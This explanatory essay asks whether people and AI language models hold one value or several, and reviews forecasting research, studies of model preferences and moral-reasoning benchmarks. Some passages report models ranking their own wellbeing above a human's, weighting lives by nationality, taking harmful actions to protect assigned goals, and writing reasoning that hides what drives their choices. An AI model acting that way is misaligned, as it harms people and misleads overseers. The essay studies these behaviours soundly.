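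A researcher who wants to learn about someone's values from the complexity of his writing has to choose issues on which those values conflict. If they conflict on 40 per cent of issues, an issue picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of involving no conflict. With five issues, the chance of missing every conflict falls to about 8 per cent. Even when an issue does involve a conflict, a pluralist might avoid weighing his values against each other by treating one as sacred, or might write simply because he was tired, so five low scores would not prove that he had only one value.

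### Are complex reasoners more often right?

The evidence is mixed on whether complex reasoners see the world more accurately, which is a separate question from whether they have better morals or values. Tetlock reported in 2005 that political experts who drew on many ideas forecast events better than experts who relied on one big idea. He called the two types foxes and hedgehogs, after an essay by Berlin. But Tetlock and colleagues also cite experiments in which complex thinkers made weaker predictions because they looked for relevance in irrelevant information, and in which they put off hard decisions or passed them to somebody else.

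Forecasting is a good test because every forecast turns out right or wrong. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). Forecasters gave probabilities for events and could add a written explanation. The researchers kept each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with explanations.

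They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Because some questions are much easier than others, they compared this score with that of the median of the previous eleven forecasts on the same question. If the median was 60 per cent, it would score 0.16, which is 0.12 worse than the forecaster. They also measured accuracy over a whole season for each forecaster who had written explanations on at least ten questions.

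OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded every explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as use of statistics, gut feeling, extreme confidence and attention to the time left. A LASSO regression, which gives zero weight to patterns that add little, combined the grades into one number. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. They did the same with 122 measures from older text-analysis programs, including AutoIC's three complexity scores.

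| Correlation with accuracy | Sixty patterns | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (55,463) | .19 | .06 |
| Forecasters over a season (1,770) | .51 | .39 |

The correlations for single forecasts are low partly because of luck. A sensible forecast of 10 per cent will look bad one time in ten. Averaging over a season removes much of the luck. The composite was also better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Accuracy rose steeply from the lowest ninth of composite scores to the third-lowest ninth, and was almost flat above that.

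### Dialectical, elaborative and oversimplified explanations

These results do not show that complex reasoners forecast better, because the composite includes much besides complexity. Its largest positive weight went to explanations whose conclusion and degree of certainty matched the stated probability. Only three of the sixty patterns correspond closely to complexity. GPT-4o identified dialectical reasoning when a writer acknowledged factors that point to conflicting conclusions, elaborative reasoning when a writer acknowledged several factors that point to the same conclusion, and simplification bias when a writer reduced a complex situation to a simplistic view.

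| Pattern | Expected link with accuracy | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical reasoning | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Elaborative reasoning | Positive | -0.001 | 0 |
| Simplification bias | Negative | -0.005 | -0.036 |

Oversimplifying was the clearest warning sign, with the largest negative weight of any pattern for forecasters. Weighing opposing factors (dialectical reasoning) and piling up supporting ones (elaborative reasoning) added nothing useful once the composite included the other patterns, and the negative weight on elaborative reasoning is too small to matter. Dialectical reasoning may still be related to accuracy, because LASSO tends to drop a pattern that overlaps with others. The composite may already credit a forecaster who weighs both sides for simplifying less and being less overconfident.

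Results for AutoIC were similar. Only one of its three scores, dialectical complexity, received any weight, and that weight was small and positive (0.004 for forecasters). None of the older measures, including AutoIC's, had a correlation above .03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A program that detects whether forecasters compare an event with similar past cases received a much larger weight (0.048 for forecasters). Knowing how often similar events happen seems to help forecasters more than considering both sides of a question.

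Karvetski and colleagues caution that their two reasoning patterns are only preliminary indicators, not a version of the 1–7 scale. A forecaster could earn full marks for dialectical reasoning with a clear "however", while a complexity scorer would check that both considerations have real weight and then look for a connection between them. Half of the explanations were also 35 words or shorter, and few people can state an interaction between two considerations in so few words. The study therefore tests whether a little complexity helps, but provides almost no evidence about levels 5 to 7.

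The complexity score is meant to be neutral, but the simplification pattern is not, because GPT-4o has to judge how complicated a problem really is to find that a forecaster has oversimplified it. GPT-4o may also have known how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out, which would make it easier to call a failed forecast simplistic. To check for this, the researchers tested the composite on questions settled in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. It still correlated with accuracy at .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters. This is reassuring about the composite but doesn't show how the simplification pattern would have done alone. The grades on this pattern also depended on whether GPT-4o was grading the other patterns too. In a trial on 500 explanations, it found at least some oversimplification in 494 when it graded this pattern alone, which did not happen when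 it had all sixty patterns in view.

One explanation from the tournament shows that simple reasoning isn't always oversimplified. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2 per cent chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster explained that time was short, that the United States insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, and that Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to do so. All three reasons made a resumption unlikely, so a complexity scorer would probably give the text a 1 or a 2. The talks did not resume, and the forecast's Brier score was 0.0004, nearly perfect. A paragraph on the diplomatic benefits of talks would have raised the complexity score, but it would have had little relevance to whether they would resume in the eleven days left.

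Readers can be misled in a similar way, because a long, well-developed case for one view evidently impresses them whether or not it is right. During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations. Their ratings correlated at .62 with a measure of length but at only .07 with accuracy, while the composite correlated with accuracy at .23 on the same texts. Length had almost no connection with the accuracy of single forecasts. Elaborative reasoning had a small positive weight in a regression that predicted the ratings, although it did nothing for accuracy. Readers did better in the 2025 data, where their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .19, slightly higher than the composite.

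These findings are all correlational. Karvetski and colleagues also examined one of the tournament's randomised comparisons, in which organisers had assigned some forecasters at random to training in probability. Among 413 people who were new to a season, those with training wrote longer explanations (42.5 words against 29.0) and used more statistics and facts, even after the researchers allowed for length. Their accuracy was not significantly better, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It shows only that people can learn to write better explanations without a detectable gain in accuracy.

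Past accuracy predicted forecasters' accuracy over a whole season better than any measure of their text did. Among 990 people who forecast in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at an average of .70, compared with .55 for the composite and .30 for the number of words. For single forecasts, the composite predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did, with average correlations of .16 and .13.

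## How can one tell whether an AI model has one overriding value or several?

The argument about closing the coal mine weighed health against wages but still rested on happiness alone, so choices are a better guide than arguments to how many values somebody has. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word, can make choices by answering questions such as "Would you prefer A or B?" or by taking actions such as sending an email. In this sense, a model values something if that thing systematically affects its choices, whether or not the model has feelings.

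A model is a monist if all its choices serve one value. A model that values only how long people live might still choose clean air, good schools and honest doctors, since all of these lengthen lives. One can test for this by comparing two policies that lengthen lives equally, only one of which also lets people speak freely. The monist model has no reason to prefer either, so a model that regularly prefers the freer policy has a second value.

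A model could also have several values but let one of them win every conflict, however little of it was at stake. If that value were length of life, the model would give up everyone's free speech for one extra minute of life, but it would choose the freer policy when two policies gave equally long lives. Its choices would differ from those of a model that valued only length of life when the options tied on that value, so a researcher who never tests such ties can't distinguish the two models.

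### Consistent choices can serve one good or several

Research on models' values has often examined whether their choices are consistent, rather than whether those choices reflect one value or several. Preferences are consistent if they cover every pair of options and are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function can then represent them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. That number can combine several values, so it doesn't show that the agent values a single thing.

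Suppose two agents rank three plans for a city. One counts only lives. The other gives one point for each life, one for every 100 jobs and two for each park.

| Plan | Lives saved | Jobs | Parks | Utility, lives-only agent | Utility, three-goods agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Factory repairs | 8 | 500 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Flood wall | 6 | 100 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

The lives-only agent prefers the clinic to the repairs and the repairs to the wall. The three-goods agent has the opposite order. Both are consistent, so a consistency test could not tell them apart. The difference appears when one good changes and the others stay fixed. If the clinic creates 400 jobs instead of 100, its utility for the three-goods agent rises to 14, and that agent now prefers the clinic to the repairs. The lives-only agent's utilities stay the same.

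Consistent choices show that an agent can compare goods, but they don't show how many goods it values. Inconsistent choices don't either. A monist that valued only saving lives, but was bad at estimating how many each option would save, might choose the clinic over the repairs, the repairs over the wall and the wall over the clinic.

### What *Utility Engineering* measured

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the consistency of the preferences of 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt showed a model two outcomes, asked which it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever came first. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs,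 a program selected the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

> P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right a mean of 0 and each a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time. The better such curves predict choices, the more coherent the preferences.

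Larger models had more coherent preferences. The researchers checked a sample of triples for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

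These measures don't show how many values an AI model has. The agent that values only lives and the agent that values three goods would both have a cycle rate of zero, and the Thurstonian model assigns each outcome a number but doesn't show why one number is higher than another.

Another part of the study comes closer. The researchers asked models about different quantities of various goods, fitted the utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b to each good, and calculated how much of one good a model treated as worth a given amount of another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If a good didn't matter to a model, its curve would be flat (a = 0), so usable exchange rates suggest that several goods matter. But these goods were all lives or wellbeing, so the results also fit a model that values only wellbeing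 and gives some people's wellbeing more weight.

The study also provides evidence that models rank some things highly as means to other things. In 20 scenarios, a starting situation led to a good or a bad ending with certain probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched the value it placed on the endings. The match disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. A model might therefore rank money, health and education highly because all three lead to the same thing, and a list of its favourite outcomes would make it look like a pluralist.

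### Strengthening one consideration step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They test whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, with the original in the middle. An invented ladder about press freedom, for example, might run from editors needing a permit for every issue at the bottom to nobody being able to punish a newspaper for what it prints at the top. After human reviewers and a second AI model checked the ladders, 100 remained. The researchers then had 16 model configurations choose between every version and each of the same 30 outside statements, 20 times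 per pair. A ladder passes against an outside statement if the model chooses each version at least as often as the one below it.

On average, 59.5 per cent of ladders passed, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, that average would mean a reversal at about one step in twelve. Coherence did not rise steadily with size within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but it improved when the model worked through a problem in writing before answering.

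| GPT-5.4 version | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These results are consistent with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, since a model can rank 500 fixed statements without cycles and still respond erratically when the wording of one changes. They also don't show that models answer at random, because models choosing between two versions from the same ladder picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time. For about 95 per cent of ladders, a version's position also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

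Some of the failures may come from the method. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. The model then nearly always gives its most likely answer, so asking a question ten times adds little information, and most results will be close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. As a result, one changed answer can look like a collapse in preference.

A model with one overriding value can also have a high pass rate, because a line passes as long as it never goes down, even if it is completely flat. A model that didn't respond to press freedom at all, for example, would pass every press-freedom ladder. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat, and a separate test found a reliable upward trend in only 58 per cent of its cases, the lowest share of any configuration.

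For the same reason, ladders could be better than cycles for counting a model's values. A lives-only agent would have rising curves on ladders about lives and flat curves on ladders about parks, while a three-goods agent would have rising curves on both. The outside statements would have to be about as appealing as the ladder's own versions, because otherwise one side would always win and the curve would be flat whatever the model valued. Ajayi and colleagues didn't use their data this way.

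### How concentrated are a model's choices?

A simple way to measure how far one value dominates a model's choices is to compare how well that value predicts them with how well several values together do. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, report such figures for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm.

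First they had the model compare the goals with each other and the harms with each other, and used these comparisons to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. Then they tried to predict how strongly the model leaned towards the harmful option in conflicts they had left out of the calculation. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

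| Predictor | R² on unseen conflicts |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | .234 |
| Severity of the harm | .302 |
| Both | .558 |

The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm together predict this model's judgments a good deal better than either does alone. That is evidence against one overriding consideration, because if avoiding harm overrode everything else, severity alone would predict almost as well as both. But it doesn't establish two basic values. The scales run from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths, so a model that weighed only human suffering could rank both goals and harms by it and produce much the same figures.

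Researchers could extend the method to more values. They would write pairs of options that differ in, say, honesty, freedom, safety and loyalty, have a model choose, and use a regression to estimate how much each difference affects its choices. The estimates can be turned into shares of the total weight. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives an effective number of values:

| Shares of the total weight | Effective number of values |
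|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.4 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.3 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |

A fall from 3.3 to 1.4 between two versions of a model would be a clear sign of narrowing, but the result would depend heavily on the questions. If the more honest option were also the safer one in 90 per cent of the pairs, safety would predict 90 per cent of the choices of a model that valued only honesty. The questions therefore have to vary each value independently and by comparable amounts, since a value that differs much more than the others between the options will seem to dominate.

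The test would also need pairs of options that serve the leading value equally. If the model chooses arbitrarily between them, it may be a monist, but if its choices follow other values, it has several, even if the leading value prevails in every direct conflict. The options should state that they have no other effects, for example that a freer press won't affect anybody's health, though the model may still choose as if the usual effects applied.

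A measurement based on one-letter answers might not apply when a model is carrying out a task. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of their conflicts into short stories. The model chose the harmful action 48 per cent of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, and 74 per cent when it had to issue a command to a software tool. When it had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, it chose the harmful action only 3 per cent of the time, mostly because 84 per cent of the runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal.

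A model could also look single-minded because of what its user or developer wrote in the prompt. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to express particular values at chosen strengths and found that a strongly weighted value tends to dominate when a prompt combines several. A fair test would run with and without such instructions and report both results.

### Studies that rank values from dilemmas

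Several studies have used dilemmas to rank models' values. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) put nine models through dilemmas that developed over five steps. It scored six values (care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty and liberty) by how often a model chose each one when it was on offer, shifting the share so that the scale ran from −0.5 to 0.5. Some values moved up or down the models' rankings between the first step and the last, whereas a value that overrode all the others should have stayed on top throughout. A ranking alone doesn't show how dominant the top value is, because that value may have won 51 per cent of its conflicts or all of them. The scores are more informative, and a score close to 0.5 would be a warning sign of an overriding value.

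Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They counted the values that appeared in the reasons given for each verdict. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all mentions in the models' reasons, compared with 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy made up 22.3 per cent for models and 5.5 per cent for people.

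By the formula above, those figures give about ten effective values for the models and around forty for the people. The models' range is much narrower, but still well above one. The comparison also favours the people, because a crowd of thousands will mention more values than any one of its members would. The study also counted words offered as justification, and a model could mention autonomy in every answer without its verdicts depending on it.

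A model can have a narrow set of values without having one overriding value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models, placed the answers on Schwartz's ten basic values and compared them with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They report that models share a "highly concentrated, idealized value core". Concentrated here means that a model's answers vary little and that models resemble one another. The three leading values for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, were universalism (concern for all people and nature), hedonism and benevolence.

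Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that models' utilities grow more alike as the models get larger, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of models' preferences in everyday dilemmas, raises the concern that AI advice will make people's values more uniform. That is a reasonable worry about society, but similarity between models doesn't show how many values each one has. Identical models could each weigh ten values, and models that differ widely could each have only one. To detect whether a model's values are narrowing, researchers have to measure how that model distributes weight among them.

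### Does AI alignment assume a single value?

Some critics think monism is built into the methods developers use for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions. In a common method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the model is adjusted to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Each answer gets a single number, whatever mixture of honesty, kindness and usefulness led to it.

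In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation. They argue that adopting this framework commits one to, among other things, treating values as monist. They also doubt that coherence in models is a significant finding, since developers train models on the assumptions of utility theory.

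Whether an agent that maximises utility counts as a monist depends on the definition. The three-goods agent maximises utility, but jobs and parks matter to it for their own sake. Smart and colleagues define pluralism as the view that value has more than one dimension and that these dimensions can't be reduced to one. By that standard the agent is a monist, because it converts everything into points. Smart and colleagues even describe Schwartz's ten-value theory as "ultimately monistic", because it settles conflicts by ranking values by importance. This is a very broad use of the word, since most people who settle a conflict between two values have in some sense ranked them. The distinction was also hard to apply, and pairs of raters agreed on whether a paper was monist or pluralist only 54 per cent of the time.

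An agent that values several goods on one scale can still go to extremes if the exchange rates between them are fixed. If each park costs as much as three lives saved, the three-goods agent will spend everything on saving lives and never build a park. Under curves like those in *Utility Engineering*, where each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, an agent would usually spread its spending. So a single scale doesn't have to produce single-minded behaviour, which depends on the shape of the curves as well as the number of goods.

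Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a deeper objection, based on Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Anyone who tries to write one has to set arbitrary weights, let the ranking of values change with context, or leave some values out. Better data would not help, because on this view there are no correct weights to find.

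The usual technical reply is to score lives, jobs and parks separately instead of using a single number, and to reject a plan only if it is worse than another plan on some score and better on none. A plan that saved five lives and created 100 jobs and no parks would be rejected, because the clinic saves more lives and does equally well on jobs and parks. The clinic, the repairs and the flood wall would all remain, and the system would not rank them. Engineers call such a set the Pareto frontier.

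Spizzirri calls this a real improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical for millions of decisions. But the same argument may count against a city council, which also has to choose between the clinic and the wall. Berlin expected societies to make such trade-offs without a common measure, and choosing the wall this year doesn't commit the council to a fixed weight for parks. The objection is strong against a developer who claims to have found the right weights and then freezes them, which is Spizzirri's main target, but weaker against a system whose choices people can question and revise.

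The dispute also affects how researchers should interpret forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues treat the more decisive answers of larger models as a sign that their preferences cover more pairs of outcomes. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't say that the two options are incomparable.

Testing small improvements offers a way round this. Suppose a model's answers split evenly between the clinic and the wall. If the two are equally good by its standards, adding one job at the clinic should make the model favour the clinic. If they have no common measure, its answers should stay split, even though it reliably prefers the clinic with the extra job to the clinic without it. Some of what Ajayi and colleagues count as incoherence could be of this kind, and the models were least consistent on personal freedom and religion, where Berlin would have expected hard conflicts. The models'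 answers were mostly decisive, which is evidence against this explanation. But at temperature zero even an undecided model would give the same answer every time, so the experiment would have to be repeated with random sampling.

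## Could complexity scores show an AI model's values narrowing to one?

Testing a model's choices takes many carefully matched questions, and researchers must decide in advance which values to vary. A complexity score would be easier to use. Developers could save copies of a model at regular points during training, ask each copy the same questions, and check whether the integrative complexity of the answers falls.

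The reasoning comes from Tetlock's value pluralism model. If an AI model at first weighed safety against privacy, but training gradually made safety override everything else, it would find it easy to decide whether a school should read pupils' private messages to catch bullying. It would have no reason to mention privacy except to dismiss it, and answers that used to score 3 or more would drop towards 1.

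Because the score ignores content, researchers wouldn't have to guess which value was taking over. They could also score any text without access to the model's inner workings. But as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that scores a language model's writing for integrative complexity, either during or after training. Karvetski and colleagues ran AutoIC on human-written explanations of forecasts.

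The proposal also relies on a theory about people, who find complex reasoning hard. A language model can write "on the other hand" as easily as any other four words. It learned to write partly from people torn between values, and it may reproduce their phrasing whatever drives its own choices.

### How well models name and weigh considerations

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured something close to differentiation and integration in models' moral reasoning in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 experts, most with doctorates, to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that she cares, and the user asks whether to force himself to eat it. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, and weighted each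 by importance.

A language model then checked which criteria other models' reasoning met on 500 of the dilemmas. The researchers mainly examined thinking traces, the text some models write while working towards an answer. "Identifying" criteria cover whether a trace mentions the relevant considerations, and "logical process" criteria cover whether it explains how they interact.

| Model | Identifying | Logical process |
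|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 52.7% | 47.9% |

*The figures are shares of criteria satisfied. The discussion in MoReBench gives 41.5% as the average for logical process, but the 14 models' own figures average 47.9%.*

All 14 models did better at naming considerations than at connecting them. They did best at avoiding harmful recommendations, satisfying 81.1 per cent of those criteria.

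MoReBench might detect narrowing better than a complexity score, because its criteria concern content. A model that had stopped giving weight to privacy would fail the criteria that mention privacy, so researchers could see which value was missing. But experts have to write the criteria for each dilemma.

MoReBench also suggests a reason scores might fall without any change in values. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, and in the other two a middle-sized one did. Chiu and colleagues suspect that larger models work out more steps without writing them down. When they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four families. If they are right, a model could become more capable during training, write less and score lower while its values stayed the same.

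Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute MoReBench's discouraging picture. They had models write criteria for judging answers, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. The same models' answers to the dilemmas scored only 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. When they used AI models to rewrite 44 per cent of the criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

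The second result is less impressive than it looks because more general criteria are easier to satisfy. The first matters more for the proposal because it suggests that models can list many considerations they leave out of an ordinary answer. A complexity score would therefore depend partly on how the question was asked. A model that no longer gave privacy any weight in its choices might still list it when asked for the relevant considerations.

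### Switching between ethical frameworks

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked at whether a model sticks to one kind of moral reason. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through each of 1,200 short moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics (which judges acts by duties) and virtue ethics (which judges them by character).

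The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only 16 to 18 per cent of the traces kept the same one throughout. This is weaker evidence against a single dominant framework than it may seem, because the leading framework in a step often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a switch. The prompt also included an instruction to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives" at the third step, which is where all three models moved towards utilitarianism. A model with one overriding value could have followed that instruction too.

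It is unclear whether the switches followed from the reasoning. The scoring model rated few of them as justified, while human annotators endorsed 94.4 per cent of those they checked. A trace would show integration if it specified when consequences should outweigh duty, but moving from duty to consequences without explanation would show differentiation at most.

Switching between frameworks also doesn't require having several values. A utilitarian might praise a nurse's honesty at one step of their reasoning only because it saves lives.

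### Models learn to sound balanced

The main obstacle to the proposal is that training teaches models to sound balanced, because it relies on people comparing pairs of answers. A rater who wants the school to read the messages and one who doesn't can probably both accept an answer that grants each side a point. A model adjusted to satisfy both raters will learn to grant those points, regardless of what it would choose if it had to act.

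*A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) compared how people and models argue about scenes of subtle sexism. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 brought in and combined more points of view than the human respondents or the older GPT-3 did. That fits the idea that later kinds of training add balance, though newer models also differ from GPT-3 in many other ways. In MoReBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Zhu and Lazar compared criteria written by models with criteria written by philosophers. Among the criteria that only one side had written, 597 of the models' were about balanced framing, compared with 103 of the philosophers'.

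Balanced prose can still draw on a narrow range of arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five leading models with 1,039 short essays that the *New York Times* had invited for 195 debates. When the models were given only the question, 3.4 per cent of their main arguments within a debate were unique, against 65.3 per cent of the human writers'. In a comparison with longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 18.4 and 78.6 per cent.

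The models also hedged more. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of their essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same, while others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

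The human figure may make people look more varied than they are, since newspapers usually invite people who disagree to a debate. The models' figure measures how much they resemble one another, not how many values each one has. But the cleanliness example counts against the proposal. The shared argument sees some merit in both positions, so it would probably score about 3, while a religious writer's single-minded essay on purification might score 1. If all models drifted towards the same few arguments, their complexity scores could stay level or even rise.

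Automatic evaluators may reinforce the drift. In about two thirds to three quarters of debates, two programs of the kind developers use to adjust models rated essays with a common main argument above essays with a rare one.

Thinking traces are not a sure solution to the problem, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its choice. The AI company Anthropic made this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

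### When the style changes but the values may not

The closest anyone has come to following such texts during training is *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The researchers trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue better about moral dilemmas from classic novels, using a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties at once. For each dilemma, the model had to argue from one of five ethical frameworks. It wrote eight arguments and judged them against each other in pairs, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

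The researchers tracked 101 features of the model's language. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, words such as "though" and "even if" became rarer and words such as "must" and "should" more common. On a separate set of everyday advice posts, the share of hedged answers fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. When a larger model graded the same answers, the fall was smaller, at about 11 percentage points.

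AutoIC relies on phrases that signal a second consideration, so it would probably have recorded a fall in complexity. Yet De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found no sign that the model had adopted one school of ethics. Most changes in style went the same way whichever framework the model had to argue from. Kantian vocabulary even became slightly rarer when the prompt asked for Kantian arguments. The trained model identified ambiguity in hard moral choices slightly more often than before training (19.1 against 16.0 per cent).

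An analyst who watched only the score might therefore have raised a false alarm, but this isn't certain, because vocabulary is a poor guide to values and the researchers didn't measure how many values the model's choices served. The prompts also asked for one-sided arguments, so the model may just have become better at the task. The study shows that a balanced style can disappear quickly when the reward changes. A developer who wanted crisper answers could cause the same fall in the score without changing the model's choices.

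### Four combinations of writing and choosing

The question about pupils' messages shows how writing and choosing can come apart. Imagine one model that answers:

> "Reading the messages would catch some bullying, but pupils would stop confiding in their friends. The more serious the reported threat, the more privacy the school can justify taking away."

A scorer would give this about a 5. Another model answers, "The school should leave the messages alone", which would get a 1 if it could be scored at all. Suppose researchers then give both models pairs of school policies that differ in how much bullying they prevent and how much they reduce privacy.

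| | Several values drive the choices | One value drives the choices |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | The model writes the long answer. It lets the school read messages after a death threat, but not after a rude nickname. | The model writes the long answer. It always picks the policy that prevents more bullying, even if that means reading every message to stop one nickname. |
| **Low score** | The model writes the short answer because its developer rewards brevity. It still lets the school read messages after a death threat. | The model writes the short answer. It never lets the school read messages, even to prevent a murder. |

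The proposal assumes that a model whose values narrow moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If the model has learned to sound balanced, it may move to the top right instead and keep the same score. A model that has learned to be blunt may move to the bottom left, with a lower score but the same values as before.

A complexity score can't distinguish the two models in the top row, because their texts are identical and only their choices differ. A researcher who has measured those choices no longer needs the score to find out how many values the model has. The score would be useful only as a quick first check for deciding when to measure choices, which takes longer. That would work only if narrowing reliably lowered the score and other kinds of training barely changed it.

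### Making models with one value on purpose

Researchers could test both requirements by training some models to serve a single value and comparing their scores with those of other models. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) shows that part of this is feasible. An and Du trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, towards utilitarian or duty-based ethics on dilemmas with two options, then tested it on dilemmas it had not seen. They scored how far its choices favoured the chosen framework over two others on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics.

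An and Du rewarded the model both for choosing the right option and for reasoning in the style of the framework. Rewarding the style would confound a test of the proposal, because a model trained to write only about duties may produce one-sided texts whatever has happened to its values. The important models for the test are those that researchers reward for their choices without grading their texts.

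*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) offers a precedent for rewarding moral choices and moral reasoning separately. It describes training models on a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Some models earned rewards for the morality of their moves, and others for reasoning that an AI judge found consistent with duty-based ethics. The researchers kept untrained copies for comparison. They had not checked the judge against human moral judgements, so a test of whether complexity scores reveal narrowing values should confirm the narrowing from the model's choices.

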